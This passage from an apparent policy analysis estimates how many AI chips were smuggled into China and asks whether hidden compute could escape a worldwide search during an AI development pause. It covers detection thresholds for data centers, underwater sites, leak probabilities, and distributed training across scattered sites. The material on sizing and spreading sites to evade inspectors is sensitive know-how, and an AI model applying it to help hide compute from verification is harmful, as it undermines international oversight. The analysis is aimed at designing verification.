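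The combined interval is narrower than either model's own because of the averaging, not because of additional evidence. The models also share some evidence. Several brokers appear in both sets of cases, and some of the chips the Financial Times saw on sale may be servers from the Supermicro case. The lower end of the interval, at least, doesn't depend on the second model, since the allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100e before any discount for error.

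Even 290,000 H100e is several times the 25,000 to 83,000 that a one-year project might need to match GPT-6 Astra from scratch. But smugglers have sold these chips to many separate buyers, so it is hard to tell from the total how many any one buyer has.

### Agreement between the estimates

There are two other public estimates. CNAS's median for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled small orders through shell companies and larger ones through cloud companies set up as fronts. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used the CNAS figure to project volumes for 2025. Epoch AI compares the medians:

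| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2025 | H100e, both years (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk, building on CNAS | – | – | 216,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in H100e than in number of chips because they assume different mixes of chips. An A100, the generation before the H100, counts as about a third of an H100e, while a Blackwell counts as two or more. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that 83 percent of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67 percent. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. By Epoch AI's figures, the number of smuggled chips rose by two thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their total computing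 power tripled.

Chip counts are easy to confuse with totals in H100 equivalents (H100e). *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. That number is close to Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips, which is equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, but it is also close to ChinaTalk's total in H100e.

The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's result, and Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and sales from CNAS. All three also depend on much the same newspaper investigations, so if boastful dealers misled the reporters, all three estimates would be too high.

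Trade statistics offer a better check because they don't depend on dealers or reporters. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $25,000 per chip, about the price of the H100s in two of Epoch AI's cases, the missing $3.2 billion would pay for roughly 130,000 chips. Some of these servers may have held no AI chips, and countries' trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Still, with a gap this large on one route, a total in the low tens of thousands of chips seems unlikely.

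CNAS also counted 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces. The stock sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, but CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

### The legal status of the main cases

| Case | Alleged quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers, about 141,000 H100e | One guilty plea; the co-founder denies the charges |
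| Megaspeed | 50,000 missing chips, or 240,000 in a later press report | US criminal investigation; the company denies wrongdoing |
| Aperia | about 10,000 chips | Singapore has charged five people and six companies |
| Earthmade Computer | over $300 million of servers | US prosecutors charged the owner in October 2026 |

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people in the Supermicro case. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company, still denied the charges that month, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged the company.

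Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but weaker evidence of its size. In the indictment, prosecutors trace only $510 million of servers to China, all in April and May 2025. At the same ratio of chips to dollars, that is about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the amount in Epoch AI's list. Prosecutors also say that most of the servers the intermediary company ordered went to China, which is why Epoch AI used half the alleged value as its lower limit.

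The Megaspeed case is much less settled. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and in a joint statement on 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments promised to act on any crime they found, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports*. A week later the United States put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed companies. International Business Times' *Megaspeed International* reported no known public charges against it as of 9 November. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left his country, and the company has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

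The largest allegation came out after Epoch AI published its estimate. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, The Information reported that companies connected with Megaspeed had moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China, but Reuters could not verify this. The alleged number is larger than the total from all of Epoch AI's cases.

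The figure looks too high. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* attributes $4.6 billion of the total to chips imported through Megaspeed. That is about the value of everything the company is known to have imported, so it would include the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found at its sites. Subtracting those leaves about 154,000 chips. Another $2 billion is for chips that went through Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, so some purchases may be counted twice.

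Reuters obtained company documents covering $13.3 billion of contracts from 2024 and 2025, but they don't prove that any equipment went to China illegally, according to Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia, descoperite într-o investigație* (2026).

The most concrete recent evidence is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data center. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, confirmed on 30 November that it had sold the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that financing documents link the rack to a site associated with a former Megaspeed executive. The rack amounts to only about 180 H100e, but its serial numbers leave little doubt that it reached Shanghai. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had previously insisted that such servers were too big to smuggle.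 Three days after Gigabyte's confirmation, he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

Some well-known cases add nothing to the total because the chips never arrived. BISI describes a $170 million scheme alongside the Supermicro one, but Gerut reports that both of its orders failed. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30 in October, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). These cases are evidence that people were still trying to smuggle chips in 2026, but not of how many chips got through.

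### What official records turn up

A search of official records finds far fewer chips than the models estimate. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together, these purchases and shipments amount to perhaps 600 chips, around a thousandth of Epoch AI's total.

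This count is consistent with the larger estimates, because C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents it had. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* explains that buyers often include the chips in large orders with many other products. The count still shows how little of the trade appears in open records, even though the buyers are public institutions. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so a chip that has escaped American controls may not be hidden from the Chinese authorities, which would matter a great deal in a pause that China had joined.

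### Chips outside the smuggling estimates

CNAS treats the chips that TSMC made for the Chinese company Huawei as a separate source of Chinese compute. Huawei has been under American trade restrictions since 2019, and investigators suspect that other companies ordered chips from TSMC on its behalf. In October 2024, TSMC told the US government about a possible breach. By April 2025 it faced a possible fine of $1 billion or more, according to Reuters reports cited by CNAS.

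The smuggling estimates leave out chips that foreign factories made for customers acting on Huawei's behalf, so the total that has escaped American controls must be higher than the estimated 660,000 H100e. Nvidia's sales records can help investigators trace a missing Nvidia chip, but only the factory's records would show how many chips it made for such a customer. In November 2026, the United States began to require a licence when Chinese companies order advanced chips from foreign factories, and TSMC and Samsung halted some shipments while they waited for approval.

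Epoch AI also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. American rules generally allowed this until November 2026, because they restricted where chips went and not who used them. The quantities could be large. Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters* describes a Megaspeed document that records a $1.52 billion order from a subsidiary of China's Alibaba for 440 Blackwell systems, as part of an agreement to supply computing power. If each system was a 72-chip rack, as the price of about $3.5 million per system suggests, the order was for about 32,000 chips, or 79,000 H100e. The documents don't show who ended up using the chips.

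Rented chips add to the compute that Chinese developers have been able to use, but counting them as smuggled would exaggerate the hidden stock.

### The total by the end of 2026

Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025. If smugglers kept up that year's pace of 480,000 H100e, the total would be about 1.1 million by the end of 2026. If smuggling almost stopped, the total would still be around 700,000, minus any chips that had failed by then.

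There are reasons to expect something in between. Investigators have disrupted several large operations, and Chinese companies that could buy H200s legally had less need for smugglers. But the H200 licences didn't cover Blackwells, which dealers had described as the most sought-after chips. The new rules also require licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. The rules should make diversion harder, but they also close off rented chips, which gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to buy smuggled ones.

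The share of the world's chips that have escaped export controls may have stayed near 3 percent or fallen, since manufacturers also shipped many chips lawfully in 2026. The absolute number matters more for a training run. With algorithmic progress of 3× a year, a one-year project beyond the frontier would need roughly 800,000 to 1.7 million H100e. A stock of 660,000 would be too few, but 1.1 million could be enough if one organisation controlled them all.

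## How large a hidden stock could survive a worldwide search?

The AI chips smuggled into China are hidden from the US government but hardly at all from the Chinese government. Among the open marketplace listings that CNAS counted, those for servers offered an average of about 1,200 chips and those for separate cards about 400. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) includes a contract that Minzu University of China awarded for a facial recognition server, part of a project to build smart classrooms. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled in total is therefore a poor guide to how many chips would stay hidden in a pause.

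If China joined a pause in good faith, its government could find most of these chips by asking the owners, who would have little reason to deny having them. It would then add them to the register. If China joined intending to cheat, it could leave them off, along with some of the chips made in its own factories, which smuggling estimates don't include.

Enforcing export controls also differs from searching for hidden chips during a pause. A smuggler has to avoid notice only while a shipment is moving, but a covert project has to avoid it for as long as the chips run. The American officials who enforce the controls also can't walk into a Chinese data center, as inspectors in a pause might. The experience with paperwork still applies, though. American rules already require exporters to trace buyers down the supply chain, yet C4ADS still found gaps in enforcement and called for stricter checks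 on intermediaries. A register built only from sales records would start with the same gaps.

### Chips that nobody can place

To estimate how many chips are missing from public records altogether, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. The paper calls the units chips, but they are probably H100e, since the total is so close to the 20 million H100e inferred earlier.

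Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of that total, about 3 million, to particular buildings. It has traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

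The last step is a guess, and the million could be too high or too low. It could be too high because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and worked mostly from public material. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes starting with news reports and satellite images, then checking permits and company disclosures. Inspectors could also demand sales records and question staff. But the million could be too low as a bound, because inspectors might know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Nvidia knew how many chips Megaspeed had imported and still couldn't find about 50,000 of them.

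The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to locate all existing chips and move them into data centers that both sides can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, reports the project's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of chips. Most chips are in data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the same plan, say that about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centers that owners could declare, though that figure describes where chips are when nobody has much reason to hide them.

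The project's supplement on covert projects considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal and faces competent American enforcement. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that the effort would end up with 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. On today's stock, that is 20,000 to 280,000 H100e, so the 1.5 percent left over in the blog post (about 300,000) looks cautious rather than central.

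These numbers are hard to compare with Koopmanschap and Barten's million, which is 5 percent of the stock, because that million is what public records might not account for before any search begins. The AI Futures Project is forecasting what one determined government could hide from a well-run search, in a scenario that assumes America makes only good decisions. A search run by a distracted or divided government would presumably miss more. The same share also amounts to more compute as the stock grows. Plan A's deal comes in the late 2020s, and if the world had 100 million H100e by then, 1.5 percent would be 1.5 million.

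According to *Introducing Plan A*, the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. That is much harder than training a model one generation past the frontier. If efficiency grows 3× a year, training such a model over two years would take about 180,000 to 320,000 H100e, so 300,000 hidden chips could defeat a short pause even if they were harmless by Plan A's standard.

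### How small a site can searchers see?

Missing chips have to be housed somewhere to run, so Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data center must be to look like other buildings, which depends mostly on cooling. A site with 10,000 H100e uses about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity and gives off nearly all of it as heat. At that scale, it normally has a row of tall cooling towers next to a building of only about 2,000 square meters. These towers stand out from above because 43 percent of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do.

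A site a tenth as large uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 H100e fits in a shipping container. The number of places to check also grows as the sites get smaller:

| Chips at the site (H100e) | Power | Data centers of at least this size worldwide | View from a satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | mostly recognizable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | hard to tell from other buildings |
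| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | nothing distinctive |

The counts are 2023 estimates that probably missed many company-owned and Chinese data centers. If a hundred teams of inspectors each visited two sites a week, they could check 1,325 sites in seven weeks, but checking 30,000 would take almost three years, longer than the pause. The counts also cover only buildings already known as data centers. A search by electricity use would also turn up cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and factories that run around the clock.

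The 10 MW threshold rests on a single piece of open research. Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program for recognizing data centers, and tested it on a sample of known ones. It recognized every facility above 10 MW and missed every one below. But the sample included only four facilities below 10 MW, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster. These four misses don't establish where detection begins to fail, which could be anywhere between 3.2 MW and the capacity of the smallest facility the classifier found.

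Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study is enough to show that searchers can find sites of 10,000 H100e, but not that they can't find smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows of. A more troubling gap is that Koopmanschap and Barten don't report the rate of false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary buildings would give inspectors a thousand useless addresses for every million such buildings in a country.

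The conversion from megawatts to chips is also approximate. Once servers and network equipment are included, 100,000 H100s use closer to 150 MW than 100, so a 10 MW site might hold fewer than 7,000 of them. Newer chips do more arithmetic for the same power, so a detection limit that stays at 10 MW will allow more compute per site with each generation.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. With deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten think searchers couldn't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They call this part of their analysis very uncertain. Public mapping efforts don't help much, since they miss sites even in the United States, where owners mostly aren't hiding them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centers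 are too obscure for it to discover and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

### A test case under the sea

A state might try to hide an even larger site underwater, where satellites can't see it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a training cluster of 100,000 H100e on the seabed. Existing underwater data centers are far smaller. Microsoft's best-known trial, off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, had 864 servers and used 240 kilowatts. The hypothetical cluster would need 150 to 200 MW and about 75 to 100 sealed pods, each more powerful than any pod that outsiders have verified.

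Teague and colleagues found that the operator of a seabed pod could manage power and cooling but not repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians fix many such faults by hand, for example by reseating a connector or cleaning a cable. On the seabed, the operator would have to raise the pod or install a great many spare parts and connections in advance. Only a rich state that cared more about secrecy than cost or speed could consider using one.

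Finding a finished cluster would still be hard. In most coastal waters, its heat would be indistinguishable from normal variation in sea temperature. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers, inside the state's territorial waters, and even then the hum they picked up could come from a wind farm or a pumping station. Searchers would have a much better chance during construction, because few ships and countries could do the work. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables needed. The closest existing industry to making the pods is building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do. Repairs would also bring ships back to the same place repeatedly.

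Teague and colleagues concluded that a cheating state would be more likely to choose a site on land than at sea. The case of a site at sea still helps in judging the upper end of Koopmanschap and Barten's range, because it shows that a search's success can depend on when it starts. If the work at sea finished before monitoring began, inspectors would have missed their best chance to notice it. The same is probably true on land, so a state that prepares early would have an advantage that later inspections only partly remove.

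### Why the risk of discovery adds up

Even if searchers would probably miss any one site, they may not miss all of them. The simplest way to see this is to suppose that each site has the same independent chance *p* of discovery in a year. If a project has *n* sites and runs for *t* years, the chance that searchers find none of them is:

chance of staying hidden = (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

The table applies this to a two-year pause, with 10,000 H100e at each site.

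| Hidden stock (H100e) | Sites | 1% yearly risk per site | 5% yearly risk | 10% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3 | 94% | 74% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 82% | 36% | 12% |
| 300,000 | 30 | 55% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 600,000 | 60 | 30% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |

Nobody has measured the yearly risk, so the columns are only illustrations, but they show why the total size of the stock matters as well as the size of each site. At a 5 percent risk, a project with 30,000 chips would probably survive the pause without losing a site, and one with 600,000 almost certainly wouldn't. Splitting the stock into smaller sites helps only if the risk per site falls faster than the size of the site. Six hundred sites with a 0.5 percent risk each are as likely to expose the project as sixty with a 5 percent risk each.

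The weak point is the assumption that sites are discovered independently. Finding one site might lead investigators to the others, which would make the project harder to hide. But a method of hiding that works at one site probably works at the rest. Suppose there is an even chance that the method works everywhere or that it fails and leaves each site with a 10 percent yearly risk. The average risk is still 5 percent, but all sixty sites now escape discovery about half the time instead of once in five hundred. Searchers can guard against a single hiding method defeating them by using search methods that fail for different reasons.

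The more people know about a covert project, the more likely it is to be exposed. Suppose 500 people know and each has a one in a thousand chance per year of telling someone outside. The chance that none of them talks in two years is about 37 percent. With 2,000 people, it is under 2 percent. Offering informers money and asylum would raise the chance of a leak, and a government that punishes their families would lower it. Small sites also have an advantage because they employ fewer people. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include protections for whistleblowers and two contain no measure for finding hidden chips.

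*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes the general argument with a model from cryptography by Aumann and Lindell. A cheat who has to stay covert fails the first time somebody notices, whereas one who doesn't care about exposure can keep trying. Inspectors can therefore combine several imperfect methods until the chance of detection, multiplied by what the cheat would lose if caught, exceeds what he expects to gain. This deters a company more easily than a great power. A government that expects a hidden model to decide its rivalry with another state may accept a high chance of exposure, especially if it doubts that anyone would punish it.

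A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* objected that one detection is enough only if it really means cheating. The objection was about devices that monitor what chips are doing, but it applies equally to the search for sites. A warm building with a steady power draw may be a refrigerated warehouse, and somebody has to go inside to find out. Inspections are therefore useful beyond their own chance of finding a site, because they can also prove or dismiss suspicions raised by other methods.

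Inspectors' access to a suspected site would depend on politics. Scher and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* under which a council approves challenge inspections, which are visits to places a party hasn't declared. The council initially has two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus, so on a plain reading either country could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would alarm the other country, but it wouldn't reveal how many chips were at the site.

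If all new chips go to monitored sites or production halts, inspectors only need to find the chips that existed when the pause began. Otherwise, they have to keep searching the same places, because buyers could hide new purchases. If factories made 10 million H100e a year and 1 percent escaped the register, the hidden stock would grow by 100,000 H100e annually. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply of new chips can be controlled because production depends on so few companies. Besides TSMC, production depends on three makers of high-speed memory and on ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

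The hidden stock would then shrink as searchers found sites, but few chips would wear out during a two-year pause. In Microsoft's underwater trial, less than 1 percent of servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, which implies that under 8 percent would fail on land. AI chips under constant load probably fail more often than those servers did, but not often enough for failures alone to make the pause effective.

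### A great power that cheats

A government that signs the pause and secretly breaks it could hide the most compute, because it can prepare before the deal, forbid its officials to talk, and control access to its territory. It also knows how much compute it has, which outsiders can only estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls its title question unanswered and tries both adding up every chip that China could have obtained and working back from what its models need for training and use. With the total so uncertain, other parties would struggle to show that a declaration was false.

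If China declared 290,000 smuggled H100e, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, outsiders would have no strong grounds to reject the figure. China would be hiding 370,000 H100e if the true number were 660,000, or about 1.3 million if it were 1.6 million. These figures exclude Chinese-made chips.

The government would then have to run the chips somewhere, and 370,000 H100e would fill 37 sites of 10,000 each. In the simple model, the chance that all 37 escape discovery for two years is 2 percent if each site has a 5 percent yearly risk of being found, and 48 percent if that risk is 1 percent. Many of the chips are in commercial use, so their current owners, technicians and customers would notice if they vanished. A government could more safely hide chips it had set aside before the deal, perhaps straight from its own factories.

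A great power with a year or more to prepare could keep a stock of H100e hidden that seems reasonable to put at 100,000 to 300,000. The upper figure is close to the top of the AI Futures Project's range, and the lower one would fill ten sites small enough that they might stay hidden. Up to a million could survive if the search is poor or starts late. The United States could cheat too, but analysts already know who owns most American chips, and misusing machines that had permission to run would be easier for an American covert project than hiding chips.

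### A state that stays outside

A country that never joins the pause has less need to hide its chips. The bigger problem is that other countries can't turn them off, even if they know about them. Satellites can still count its large sites without its consent, but inspectors have no right to enter them. Aerial surveillance needs access to its airspace and power monitoring needs its electricity companies to cooperate, so neither would usually be available.

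The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would deal with countries that don't join mainly by denying them chips. Its parties also promise to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop dangerous AI development in those countries. Scher and colleagues cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning. It has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after leaving. They argue that a ban on superintelligence couldn't allow even one such exception.

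The compute available to such a state depends almost entirely on how many chips it bought before the supply stopped. Sellers' records should give a fair estimate of that number, which for most countries would be small compared with the American and Chinese totals. But Megaspeed alone imported more than 100,000 chips, so a country that hosts even a few foreign data centers could start the pause with that many. Those chips should count against any limit on unmonitored compute, even though their location is known.

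### A private group

A company or criminal organization inside a complying country has none of these protections. The police can search its buildings, the electricity company can report its consumption, and its employees can go to the authorities without betraying their country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that governments with enough political will could register every data center that uses more than 1 MW, about 1,000 H100s, in under a year. The draft treaty sets a much lower threshold, covering any cluster above 16 H100e, on the grounds that very few individuals own more.

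Buying the chips would itself be risky. At the average quantities in the Chinese listings, collecting 10,000 chips would take eight to 25 purchases, and each seller could be an informer or already under investigation. A group that bought its chips before the pause would avoid this risk, but it would still have to pay for the site and keep its staff quiet for a year or two.

Such a group could probably keep at most a few thousand H100e running, with 10,000 as a generous upper limit. That is probably too few to train a model matching GPT-6 Astra from scratch in a year, but more than enough to continue training an open-weight model.

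## Could scattered or smuggled chips work as a training cluster?

A great power that hid 300,000 H100e at 30 sites would have 30 medium-sized clusters with slow links between them, which is much less useful than one cluster of 300,000. The chips would probably be a mixture of types, and the manufacturer wouldn't repair them. The chip requirements so far assume that all the chips train one model at 35 percent of their theoretical speed, as in a well-run data center. A hidden stock would fall short of that speed by an amount that depends on its links, memory, power supply and how often its hardware fails.

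### What chips send each other

To train a large model, developers usually run many copies of it at once, each on its own group of chips. Each group processes a different batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust every weight to reduce the model's errors. The groups then average their gradients, make the same adjustment and start the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips repeat this cycle several times a second, and that distance slows the process. Light in a fiber-optic cable travels at two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and every connection on the way adds a delay.

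Capacity is a bigger problem than delay. In a typical H100 data center, each chip has its own network link of about 400 gigabits a second and a much faster one to the other chips in its server. Pluralis Research, a company that develops training over the internet, puts internet links at 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data center in *Decentralized Training Looms*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers an extreme case in which a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 is trained over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each exchange of gradients would take about eight days, and the run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so training would take about 5,000 years.

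Researchers get around this by exchanging less data. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the total change to its weights. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send 500 times less data and the model is only slightly worse. Later versions send the changes piece by piece while the chips keep computing, and store each weight's change in 4 bits instead of 32.

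Compression has limits. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding the changes from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error by only 0.09 percent, but rounding them to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent. Other researchers have made 2 bits work by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later exchanges.

### How large a run has anyone managed?

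*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published training run over ordinary internet connections. Volunteers who earned rewards through a blockchain trained a model with 72.7 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. At most 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) chips. The chips computed for 20 minutes, exchanged heavily compressed changes to the weights for 70 seconds, and repeated, so they spent 94.5 percent of the time computing. In an earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, the chips spent about 82 percent of the time computing, with a model a seventh of the size.

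Utilisation, as the training formula defines it, would have been much lower than that 94.5 percent. Judging by the number of tokens each participant processed per round, eight B200s would have run at about a fifth of their theoretical 16-bit speed, well below the 35 percent assumed for a good data center.

The model performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA 2 70B, which had trained on almost twice as much text. It scored 67.1 against LLaMA's 65.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6 against 84.3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. But LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, and nobody trained the same model in a single data center for comparison, so these scores can't show how much the slow links reduced the model's quality.

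| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, over the internet | 6 × 10^22 | 0.13 |
| Covenant-72B, over the internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 140 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, rough | 7–9 × 10^26 | 1,500–1,900 |
| Assumed target beyond the frontier | 5 × 10^27 | 10,000 |

This gap offers limited reassurance. Epoch AI found that training over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier training had recently grown about fivefold. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because it doesn't expect volunteers to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. But Epoch AI concluded that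 a frontier-sized run over the internet is probably feasible from an engineering standpoint. A government with 300,000 hidden H100e would already have the chips that volunteers lack, so Epoch AI's main reason for doubt wouldn't apply to it.

Each of its sites would also hold many more chips than a volunteer's eight. Companies already train across several large sites linked by dedicated fiber. According to Transformer, Google trained its first Gemini model in multiple data centers, and Microsoft has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its own. Nobody has published a frontier run over links as slow as Covenant-72B's, but the published runs don't show what a well-funded developer could do with better links.

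*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because the conventional run lacked the extra capacity that a company would normally reserve for it.

A frontier model would need more network capacity than that. Suppose 300,000 H100e train a model with a trillion weights, 100 billion of them active for each token, and each step covers 63 million tokens, the batch size Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek-V3. A step would take about 0.36 seconds. If the sites exchanged 4-bit changes to the weights every 500 steps, or about every three minutes, each site would need roughly 44 gigabits a second. That is around ten times what DeepMind used, but 4,000 times less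 than the sites would need to exchange 32-bit gradients after every step. Adding chips makes each step shorter, so a larger project needs either faster links or more steps between exchanges, which lets the copies of the model diverge further.

### The price of training apart

Copies that train separately drift apart, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI took the size of this loss from the scaling laws of Charles and colleagues (2025), who trained models with DiLoCo on different numbers of nodes (separate groups of chips). Going from one node to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so the run needs 1.5 times as much to reach the same result. Extending the trend to 10,000 nodes gives a penalty of about six. The two figures fit a simple rule:

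compute penalty ≈ (number of sites)^0.195

For 30 sites, the rule gives about 1.9. Nobody has confirmed this for a large model at that many sites, and newer results suggest that the penalty may be smaller. Douillard and colleagues trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights across eight separate groups of chips and got roughly the same benchmark scores as ordinary training. After a short run on 26 billion tokens, the 2-billion-weight model averaged 54.4 on text benchmarks, against 55.1 for ordinary training. After 1.3 trillion tokens, it was slightly ahead, at 64.9 against 64.5. With 16 groups, the scores fell a little, but Douillard and colleagues expect larger models and longer training to reduce that loss.

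These models are far smaller than frontier models, and benchmark averages are a coarse way to detect a compute penalty, because recovering even a few tenths of a point could take a meaningful amount of extra compute. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* also describes DiLoCo's exchanges as bandwidth-heavy and vulnerable to slow or failed machines. A penalty ranging from no extra compute to double the compute therefore seems reasonable for a few dozen sites.

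Different chips can work together if each site runs at its own pace. Douillard and colleagues combined two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest groups of chips 18 percent behind the fastest, and added 10 percent variation in speed. The chips did useful work 84 percent of the time when every group had to wait for the rest, and 100 percent when they didn't, with about the same model scores. A smuggled stock would be far more uneven. A Blackwell can do about eight times as much arithmetic per second as an A100, and nobody seems to have tested a gap that wide.

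Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips better than pre-training does, because most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which machines can do separately. The attempts can come from a version of the model that is a few steps out of date, so the machines don't have to wait for each update. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, this way on more than 800 machines, using four times as much compute to generate attempts as to update the model. As developers move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, slow connections between machines will be less of an obstacle to secret training during a pause.

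### Why the model has to fit

A group of chips can train a model only if its memory can hold everything that changes at each step. For every weight, the group stores the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, uses these averages to decide how far to move each one. Stored in 32 bits, or four bytes, the four numbers take up 16 bytes:

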